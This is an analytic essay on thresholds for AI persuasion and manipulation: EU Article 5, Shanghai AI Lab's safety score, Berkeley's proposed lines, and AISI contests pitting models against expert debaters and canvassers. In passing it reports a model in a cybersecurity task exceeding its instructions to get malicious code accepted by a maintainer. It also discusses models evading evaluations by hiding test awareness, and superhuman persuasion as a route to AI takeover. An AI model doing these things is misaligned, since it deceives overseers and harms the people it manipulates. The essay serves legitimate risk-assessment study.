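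An authority applying Article 5 can look at what a system did to particular people, which a test before release can easily miss. Suppose the healthy-living chatbot has a million users, 200 of them follow its dangerous advice, and five have heart attacks. In an experiment with 1,000 users, an average of 0.2 would follow the advice, so the researchers would most likely see no one do so. The chatbot's average persuasive effect would be close to zero, far below any plausible capability threshold. But five heart attacks are clearly significant harm, and the authority could examine the conversations that led to them.

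A court could also settle questions that are very hard to answer in advance. OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical depended on a person's "natural interest", which nobody can specify for all adults and all actions. A court only has to decide whether a particular pensioner, who lost savings after receiving particular messages, was able to make an informed decision. It can find that loss significant without setting a minimum sum for everyone. Later courts can compare new cases with old ones, and companies can learn from the decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have the facts of a case, so it needs a test result it can act on.

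Judging whether manipulation has caused significant harm usually depends on somebody noticing the manipulation. Victims of romance fraud eventually discover that their money has gone, but a voter steered by a chatbot may never suspect it. If a campaign changed 1% of 10 million votes, nobody could identify the 100,000 voters involved, though a randomised experiment could detect the average effect. Election manipulation also fits Article 5 awkwardly, because the Commission's main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it treats wider harm to society as something that may compound them. The Code, however, explicitly mentions democratic processes.

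The other weakness is that fines come after the harm. A fine can't undo the effect of manipulation on an election, and it is unlikely to deter a criminal using a stolen model. The duty to add safeguards before release helps when the provider can foresee the harm, but the model may already be dangerous to the people testing it. The Code's thresholds apply during development, so they could in principle protect testers too.

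Cases under Article 5 could eventually help companies set better thresholds for manipulation, just as records of real cyberattacks helped Google set better ones for hacking. Well-documented cases would show how many people a system reached, how many acted on what it told them and how much they lost. A company needs those figures to work out how much harm a given test result implies.

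## Numerical warning lines proposed in Shanghai and Berkeley

METR left its manipulation tier blank, and Google has not published its alert threshold. Shanghai AI Lab did publish a number, in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to self-replication, recommends a "safety score" of 0.4 as the warning line for persuasion and manipulation.

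The lab sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development, release, or both until it has dealt with the risk. The yellow line works much like an alert threshold, except that it calls for safeguards immediately.

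### How the score works

In the lab's main experiment, a person rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model for more than five turns, and rated the statement again. The model posed as a helpful assistant while arguing against the person's starting opinion. If the person began at 5 or below, the lab subtracted the first rating from the last. If they began at 6 or above, it subtracted the last from the first. A positive result means the person moved toward the position the model argued for.

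The successful persuasion rate is the share of conversations with a positive result, and the safety score is what remains:

safety score = 1 − successful persuasion rate.

A lower score is worse. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a persuasion rate of 60%, so a model that persuades 63% of people scores 0.37 and enters the yellow zone.

The score does not measure how far people move or what they are persuaded of. In a hypothetical example, one model moves 70% of people one point towards banning plastic cutlery, while another persuades 5% of people to send their savings to a stranger. The first model would get a warning with a score of 0.30, while the second would count as safe with 0.95.

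Shanghai AI Lab also describes no control group, which matters more here than in most persuasion experiments. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Because the model argued against each person's starting view, that drift counts as successful persuasion, and someone who began at 1 or 10 could move only in the model's direction. If 25% of people would have moved that way after an unrelated conversation, a persuasion rate of 63% would represent an effect of 38 percentage points.

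The lab also reports average shifts of 1.83 to 2.36 points, but these can't be averages over everyone. For the weakest model, only 41% of people moved in the intended direction, and an overall average of 1.83 would require a much wider spread of results than the lab reports. The figures may be the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

### People and models as persuadees

In the experiment, 8,913 people each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear power, gene editing and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. The lab then repeated it with OpenAI's o4-mini model as the one being persuaded, and drew the model's starting opinions from those of the human participants. In a third test, o4-mini voted for or against ballot proposals, and the lab randomly chose which side the persuader argued for.

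The table shows the successful persuasion rates of the nine models that took part in all three tests.

| Persuader | People | o4-mini, opinions | o4-mini, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
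| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 49.1% | 59.3% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the line with human persuadees, yet in its abstract the lab puts most models in the yellow zone "due to their effective influence on humans". That classification depends on the tests with o4-mini, where the lab says nearly all the models crossed the line and achieved persuasion rates above 80%. The results in its tables are more mixed. On opinions, eight of ten models exceeded 60% and six exceeded 80%. On votes, 20 of 23 models and settings exceeded 60%, and nine exceeded 80%.

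The voting results also raise a question about what 0.4 means. Since the lab chose the target side at random, a persuader that changed nothing would succeed about half the time. The lab allows for this with a different formula, which divides the safety score by 0.5. A persuasion rate of 80% then gives

(1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Under this version of the score, a model reaches the line at 80% rather than 60%, and only nine of the 23 cross it. The lab uses the 60% figure to explain its recommended line and doesn't discuss the difference.

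o4-mini was much easier to persuade than people were. The average persuasion rate was 76% with o4-mini and 51% with people, and Shanghai AI Lab concluded that models can't directly stand in for people in a risk assessment. It hoped that researchers could correct for the gap, because the two sets of results followed a similar trend. The trend has large exceptions, though. GPT-4o was the second-weakest persuader of people and the second-strongest persuader of o4-mini, so lowering every score by the same amount would still rank it wrongly.

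Persuading a model can be dangerous in itself. An AI agent that negotiates contracts or approves payments could do a lot of damage if another agent persuaded it to act badly, and the lab warns about such systems. But that risk depends on what the agent has permission to do, so a warning line meant to protect voters is unlikely to be set at the right level for it.

### Why the lab could not test a red line

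For persuasion, the red line stands for "unacceptable, severe, or autonomous mass manipulation". Shanghai AI Lab said its experiments could not fully assess this, because each persuadee had only one short session and the lab did not follow people or AI agents over time. It recommended long-term tests with many agents in real deployments for any model approaching the red line.

This is a sensible reason for caution, but it also weakens the yellow line, because a warning line is useful for its position relative to something worse. The lab doesn't know whether a model with a 60% persuasion rate is close to mass manipulation or far from it, and a persuasion rate might even be the wrong kind of quantity to compare.

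The lab's biological tests had a firmer basis. One yellow line, at 41.3%, is the average error rate of human experts on two tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so a model crosses it by making fewer mistakes than the experts' average. The lab called its biological lines preliminary too. For persuasion, it based the 0.4 line on its "empirical evaluation" and didn't tie it to a human persuader, a baseline or an estimate of harm.

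### The 2026 version

In February 2026, the lab published version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarised the earlier experiment with people but did not repeat it. They tested ten newer models on the other two tasks, again having them try to persuade a single AI model, which they call "the fixed voter" but do not name.

On opinions, persuasion rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 to 98.8% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 82.6%. On votes, rates ranged from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for Doubao. All ten models exceeded 60% on both tests.

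Doubao ranked last on the opinion test and first on the voting test. Both tests are meant to measure how well a model persuades another model in conversation, so a single "persuasiveness" score hides large differences between tasks. Neither test measures how well a model persuades people.

Liu and colleagues blamed the high rates mainly on the model being persuaded. Developers train models to please their users, and the researchers call the resulting tendency a "compliance-obedience bias". To counter it, they used 9,566 records of human behaviour to teach two small models how people resist persuasion, then rewarded the models for holding to their views. The average shift fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one. The average shift that Claude Sonnet 4 produced in the smaller model fell from 4.09 points to 1.80.

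Claude had not changed, so the test measures how easily the persuadee is swayed as well as how persuasive the model is. A lab could move a model's result well towards the safe side of the warning line by choosing a persuadee that is harder to persuade. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore not good evidence that newer models persuade better unless the persuadee stayed the same.

The persuasion chapter of the new version doesn't mention the yellow line, so it is unclear whether 0.4 still applies. The 2025 summary table assigned most risks to a zone, but the 2026 table has no zone column. The project's web summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, also gives persuasion rates without a warning line. It lists rates of "80–98%" as a sign that AI could influence opinion on a large scale, but doesn't mention there that the persuadee was a model. The highest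 rate the lab has measured with people is still 63.1%.

### When nearly every model has crossed the line

A warning line is meant to identify the models that need extra care, but it can't distinguish between new models if they all cross it. Also, Gemini 3 Pro failed to persuade in only 1.2% of its conversations, so a model with twice its ability could hardly score higher on this measure.

The line may not have been too low, because perhaps every current model does need stronger safeguards against manipulation. If so, developers should add them. But Shanghai AI Lab was mostly testing other organisations' models and had no power to restrict them. Anyone can download QwQ-32b, the top persuader in the lab's 2025 voting test at 97.2%, so nobody can give it the controlled release that the yellow zone requires.

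Shanghai AI Lab could also raise its warning line, as Google may do with its alert threshold when a model is still far from the critical level. But the lab has no red line that it can test, so it has no comparable way to justify the change and would probably set the warning line just above whatever the latest models can do. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, warn that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially.

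### Berkeley's recommended threshold

The Berkeley paper is dated February 2025, five months before the first Shanghai report, and sets thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Under persuasion and manipulation, Raman and colleagues would call a model's risk intolerable in either of two cases:

- The model helps attackers do better than existing techniques at extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for successful fraud.
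- The model produces misinformation "causing immediate severe harms" that faster spread could make worse.

They chose this category because targeted propaganda can undermine elections, social cohesion and personal autonomy. Their example is a model that uses covert, personalised conversations to recruit people into extremism. Neither threshold clearly covers that example, because a recruiter can succeed without committing fraud or saying anything false.

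The supporting evidence doesn't match the thresholds very well either. It consists of studies in which personalised or AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, along with OpenAI's statement that o3-mini had human-level persuasion. This evidence shows that AI can persuade, but not how much fraud or illness results.

Raman and colleagues' case study of the misinformation threshold covers only false information that a model spreads without intent to deceive. In their example, false claims about vaccines during a pandemic could harm the people who believe them, then others through infection, and then the economy as the pandemic drags on.

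To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, testers would combine several kinds of evidence. They would measure how often the model gets facts wrong and whether its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They would also estimate how severe the harm would be in the intended use, whether anyone could reverse it, and how far and fast the false claims could spread. One tool for estimating spread is a six-level scale that runs from a claim confined to one community on one platform to a claim that provokes a policy response.

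Raman and colleagues would set the acceptable error rate according to the use, with stricter limits for medicine and criminal sentencing than for advice about house plants, where mistakes do little damage. They would bar developers from deploying a model for sensitive uses if both its uncertainty and its estimated risk were high.

The paper's example of a numerical misinformation threshold uses placeholders, with threat actors using a model to increase the reach of misinformation by "x%" and push engagement past "y%". The paper does give specific numbers for other risks. It considers a model an intolerable weapons risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points, and an intolerable risk of deceiving its testers if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time.

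### Exact numbers and real harm

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Their own persuasion threshold doesn't meet this standard, because two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a harm was severe or immediate. The Shanghai line meets it much better, because once the lab has settled on a formula, a persuadee and a set of topics, anyone with the data can calculate the score and compare it with 0.4.

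But agreement between evaluators only makes a line precise. A valid line must also separate dangerous models from safe ones, and there is little evidence that 0.4 does. The score counts a one-point change of mind about plastic cutlery as a success, and it varies with how stubborn the persuadee is. GPT-4o ranks near the top or the bottom depending on whether the persuadee is a machine. Berkeley's threshold, by contrast, names harms that plainly matter, but a developer couldn't use it to fail a particular model before release.

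The important uncertainty about the Shanghai score is what a 60% persuasion rate leads to outside the laboratory. More participants or more conversations about nuclear power would make the rate more precise but wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. The sample with human persuadees was already large. If the lab divided the conversations evenly, each model had roughly 3,000, which is enough to place its persuasion rate within about two percentage points.

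Berkeley's warning line for deception is 60% accuracy at telling tests from real use. A model that can't tell them apart should guess correctly half the time, so 60% is a small but meaningful step above chance. Raman and colleagues call the line preliminary and admit a serious flaw. A model that knew when it was being tested could answer at random, score about 50%, and stay below the line however deceptive it became.

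### The case for drawing lines early

Raman and colleagues know that their thresholds are rough but think developers and governments should adopt such thresholds anyway. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because good evidence is scarce and the purpose is to prevent severe harm rather than respond to it; proof that a level of persuasion is catastrophic may come only after the harm has occurred.

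They use misinformation as a cautionary example and ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold for it. Over 80% of the misinformation risks in a database they consulted arose after developers had released their models. They suggest that years of social media have made people more tolerant of false information, so a line drawn now may be looser than one drawn a decade ago would have been.

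They also want a margin of safety, so they recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe. Safeguards are easy to get around, testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But they don't want a line so low that any detectable effect crosses it, since that would punish developers for testing carefully. Small effects, and results too uncertain to place on one side of the line, should lead to more tests.

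In the Shanghai tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded 58.3% of people, which puts it in the green zone. But with about 3,000 conversations, the plausible range runs from about 56.5% to just over 60%, so a developer following the Berkeley advice would have tested the model further.

Others have since called for lines on manipulation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records discussions among experts and treats red lines for large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety as a critical priority. Its specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

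The argument for early lines is most convincing when crossing one leads to a small step, such as another round of tests, because a mistaken line then wastes only some time and money. The argument is much weaker for a line that would halt development, because a developer told to stop a valuable project over a score like 0.4 would reasonably ask how the score relates to harm. Raman and colleagues accept part of this, saying that some of their thresholds should lead to closer risk management rather than an immediate halt.

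Publishing a provisional number also lets other people find its flaws. Shanghai AI Lab published its formulas and results, so a reader can work out that only one model crossed the line with people, or that a different formula would move 11 others back across it. But the full benefit comes only if whoever set the line revisits it when new results arrive and explains whether it still stands, which the 2026 persuasion chapter doesn't do.

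## The best human persuaders as the line

Shanghai AI Lab's warning line doesn't refer to any human persuader, so it is hard to picture what a model that crosses it could do. A line at the level of the best human persuaders is easier to picture, because most people have some idea of what a great politician or salesperson can achieve. OpenAI used human comparisons for most of its 2023 scale, with a "country-wide change agent" near the top. A newer scale comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, where Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, divides persuasive ability into four tiers:

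- *Median human*: an ordinary person.
- *Median professional*: a typical professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating.
- *Peak human*: the best people in a particular field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in diplomacy.
- *Genuinely superhuman*: meaningfully better than the human peak in several important ways.

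Linch calls the tiers crude and doesn't say what a developer should do when a model reaches one, so none of them is a capability threshold yet. Besides winning arguments, the tiers cover capturing attention, building relationships, changing what people think others believe, inventing ideologies and lying. The best human persuaders differ from field to field, since a great comedian may be bad at negotiating a treaty. A model could therefore reach the human peak in one kind of persuasion and stay far below it in another.

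### Why the human peak might be dangerous

OpenAI argued in 2023 that AI is dangerous partly because it makes persuasion cheap. A model as good as the best human persuaders would make even the rarest kind of persuasion cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an AI better than experts could also replace the professionals that governments, companies and campaigns employ for text-based persuasion, while a weaker one could only assist them.

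That would probably shift power towards whoever could get the best AI. If both sides in a contest had equal access, power might shift instead to the AI's developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. But Hackenburg and colleagues also think that cheap, expert persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, so the change would not always be harmful.

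In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch argues that AI that persuades as well as the best humans could be catastrophic even if it never took control from people. It could lead people to believe false things just when they have to make important decisions about AI. It could also lock them into preferences they would have abandoned on reflection.

Linch worries most about the tier above the best human persuaders, because superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Tadepalli (2026) gives the usual reasoning in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*: an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world on its own. Unlike an AI at the human peak, a superhuman one would face no human opponents as skilled as itself.

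An AI would reach Linch's superhuman tier if it were substantially better than Clinton at politics, or than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at corporate politics. It wouldn't need hypnosis or irresistible arguments. That is well below OpenAI's old Critical level, which required a model to convince almost anyone. More than half of American voters chose somebody else in each of Clinton's presidential elections, so an AI could be much better than he was and still fail to persuade many people.

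It also matters whether superhuman persuasion arrives before other dangerous abilities. In October 2023, Altman wrote that he expected it well before AI became superhuman at general intelligence. Linch has recently come to think superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If it does arrive first, a line at the level of the best human persuaders could work as an alert threshold, giving developers time to prepare for the more dangerous tier.

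### The contest with human experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the most thorough comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI or Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The team published the first results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

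In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten statements about British policy. The AI was one of several leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and was told to persuade by providing information. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The researchers started with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, then looked for more persuasive ones. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth back to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters got three weeks' notice and chose the ten statements by vote. The researchers later recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising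 firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The researchers offered all these people money to persuade well. The best tournament winner, debater and canvasser could each win £1,000, with smaller prizes for the next three in each group. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. This bonus averaged roughly £8 to £10 and grew with their effectiveness relative to the AI.

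The table shows each group's persuasive effect and the AI's lead over it, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | a week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
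| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours' research, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1* |

*Measured against the AI's results in the same experiment. The other figures use its average across the experiments.

The debaters beat ordinary people by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that. People seem to differ little at this task, so setting the line at champion debaters instead of the average person would raise it by only a few points.

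Because an average can hide an exceptionally persuasive person, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people from the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. This method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, because each person had only about eight to 25 conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates.

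From these results, the researchers calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being better than the AI. This is convincing evidence about good persuaders, but little evidence about the very best. People with Clinton's ability are far rarer than one in a thousand, and a study of a few hundred people can't show how far above average they would be.

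The AI was also better at getting people to change sides. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some of these opponents were probably close to the midpoint and needed only a small push. More than half didn't switch, even though they had nothing to lose by switching, so the AI was still far from being able to convince nearly everyone.

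### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In board games, the best human players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them. To test whether persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

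After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured separately in each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers then made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI's conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with the debaters' 4.7, so it may have been slightly less persuasive per message.

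The most likely explanation is that the AI normally fits more facts, or apparent facts, into a conversation. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12. This made the AI less persuasive, and the people it was trying to persuade rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

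The persuadees were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. In these conversations, the AI's ability to produce plausible claims very quickly set it apart from a champion debater. Whether it surpasses the best human persuaders therefore depends partly on whether speed and volume count as persuasive skill.

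The rules of the experiment may have made that difference larger than it would be elsewhere. Persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, which kept the humans from using AI but also from using prepared answers. A campaigner with a good file of arguments could send 300 words almost as quickly as the AI, and might do better than the debaters did.

### Donations to Save the Children

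The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also beat professionals at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked either to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

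The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People who talked to the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more. People also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which is surprising if the AI's only advantage is its supply of facts.

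Linch thinks the paper overstates this result considerably, because persuading people to give away a fraction of a pound may be very different from raising money in the real world. By the firm's own figures, its donors had given about £36.50 each, which supports this objection. A canvasser who is good at persuading people to give that much of their own money may not be especially good at getting another ten pence from a bonus the researchers have just given them. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

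### Which line the AI crossed

The first version of the paper concluded that AI was more persuasive than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported this under the heading "Superpersuasion". The revised version claims only that AI was more persuasive in text conversation than the experts the researchers tested.

The AI clearly beat the median human in these conversations. It also beat professionals, but Linch's second tier compares AI with professionals doing their own job. The canvassers and debaters were both outside their usual setting, since canvassers are used to talking to people rather than typing to them, and debaters train to speak in front of judges. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that people may be more persuasive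 face to face. But they point to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening on a video call did not increase persuasion.

The experiments also removed most of what makes a famous persuader influential. Every persuader started as an anonymous stranger and had one short conversation. A popular preacher has followers who choose to listen, trust what they hear and come back every week, and allies who repeat the message to their friends. Audience size alone can matter more than skill. The AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as an ordinary person, whereas someone with 10 million followers has 1,000 times the audience of someone with 10,000.

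AI may be able to acquire some of these advantages. AISI's Anna Gausen counts persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking as three abilities that give AI influence over people (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*). In long-term studies, people wanted more of an AI's companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking. Such a model might win the trust that the AI in the contest lacked, without making better arguments. A threshold based only on single conversations with strangers would miss this kind of influence.

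Linch ranks AI between professionals and the best human persuaders in laboratory tests, but between the median human and the median professional in the real world. Linch calls this a fairly conservative view, because most researchers who run such experiments would give more weight to their results and rank AI higher.

A company that promised to act when its model became "as persuasive as the best humans" could therefore defend opposite conclusions about the same model. It could avoid this by naming the task, the medium and the human group in advance. For example, the threshold could be beating champion debaters in a 14-minute text conversation about policy, which the AI in these experiments has already met. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model could build a political movement as well as the people who are best at it.

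### Persuasion outside the laboratory

If AI is already better than experts at persuasion, its effects should perhaps be visible by now. Lin and colleagues ran the experiments closest to real politics, during national elections in the US, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. They randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. These conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts do, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political adverts.

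As in the contest with experts, information seems to account for most of the persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, reports that the chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one supporting Kamala Harris. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it was encouraging to see evidence persuade people, but that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate.

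The election experiments show that AI can influence even people who have been hearing about the candidates for months. But the researchers had recruited the participants, who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

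Tadepalli found the same problem in the American midterm elections of November 2026. A few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans might have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

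This is weak evidence about the line. An advert is not a conversation, and an AI-generated advert may be no more persuasive than an ordinary one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Even very persuasive chatbots would have left little trace in the results. Suppose that all of the 1.7% who replied had a full conversation, and that each conversation had the 21-point effect on votes that Velez and colleagues found for a single open one. The result among targeted voters would move by

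1.7% × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

Nobody could find an effect that small in an election where the polls were wrong by four points, so we can learn very little from the midterms about how persuasive AI is once someone is talking to it. The midterms are better evidence that a campaign can have a very persuasive model and still gain almost nothing from it.

The cost of reaching people also weakens OpenAI's original argument that AI would make persuasion nearly free. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A budget of $100,000 would win about 1,300 to 2,100 votes instead of 1,000. If reaching voters makes up most of the cost, a model twice as persuasive as a canvasser would roughly halve the cost per vote. That could decide a close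 election, but the saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating AI conversation would suggest.

### Lag, little use and hidden use

The effects may also be missing because people have not yet made much use of AI's abilities. The contest with experts appeared only five months before the midterms, and campaigns put most of their AI money into adverts. Perhaps campaigns will learn to start more conversations, or find settings in which voters are more willing to talk. If so, an absence of visible effects in 2026 would be weak evidence about what to expect in 2028.

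Linch's evidence on jobs counts against this explanation, though not decisively. Software engineers adopted AI very quickly once it could do many of their tasks at a professional level, while companies in fields that rely on persuasion have adopted it at about the normal rate for office work. If AI were already better than professionals at most of what salespeople and marketers do, their employers would probably have noticed. Those employers may be slower to change, or text conversations with strangers may be only a small part of the job.

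Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that influence is often less obvious in everyday life than in experiments. Someone might ask a chatbot about dinner and learn that a dish is a politician's favourite. But the covert campaign run by Velez and colleagues suggests that influence this slight may not achieve much.

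The evidence for hidden persuasion is better among people who are already arguing. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its tests. Linch reports that GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. Paid evaluators in OpenAI's test had put the same model at about the 78th, but the two figures measure different things. The Zurich accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black opponent of Black Lives Matter, which no ethics committee would normally allow. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, because anyone using AI to cause a catastrophe would cheat too.

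Experiments that follow ethical rules may therefore underestimate how much AI can persuade people who are listening, even if they overestimate how many will listen. The Reddit study doesn't show how many people would listen elsewhere, because the forum's members had come to have their views challenged.

Hidden use also makes it hard to draw conclusions from failed campaigns. OpenAI has published reports on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, and Tadepalli finds the operations almost comically ineffective. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did. But the reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice. Still, an operation that changed millions of votes would probably show up in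 polls or results, even if nobody could identify who was behind it.

### People who are already listening

A fundraiser or a propagandist has to get people's attention before persuading them, but some people have to read what an AI writes as part of their job. An employee may be testing a model's answers, or a manager may have to decide whether its explanation of a suspicious act is good enough. The laboratory results apply more directly to these people than to voters, because they already have long text conversations full of technical claims. Drawing the line at the best human persuaders would therefore make more sense for this kind of persuasion than for mass politics.

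AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of research with over 80,000 participants, describes how a model working on a cybersecurity challenge in the summer of 2026 went beyond its instructions. It tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The model didn't need a large audience or a famous name, because maintainers read proposed changes as part of their job.

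The review also lists cases of people using AI to influence others. State-linked groups have used it to create false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and extremists have used it to expand their recruitment. Employers who advertise a job are already looking for applicants, so a fake applicant easily gets the attention that a campaign chatbot struggles to get.

Expertise may offer these people some protection. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among persuadees who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Testers can also take their time, look up claims and ask a colleague, which the persuadees had little chance to do during a 14-minute conversation. But the AI's lead was large even among the better informed, and checking 37 claims from one conversation could take a careful tester several days. None of the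 experiments measured how well AI can persuade professional testers that a dangerous model is safe. A company that wants to set a line for that danger would have to test the AI's persuasiveness on such testers, and could compare the AI with their most persuasive colleague.

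## What each definition would take to measure

A definition must first specify whom the model has to persuade, because a threshold set for the general public may not fit the few people with authority over AI systems. It must also specify what share of them the model has to persuade, what they must come to believe or do, and how much they must lose by it. It then needs to state the amount of contact, the tools the model may use, the baseline for comparison, and the harm that would follow. If a definition omits any of these, testers have to choose for themselves and may choose differently.

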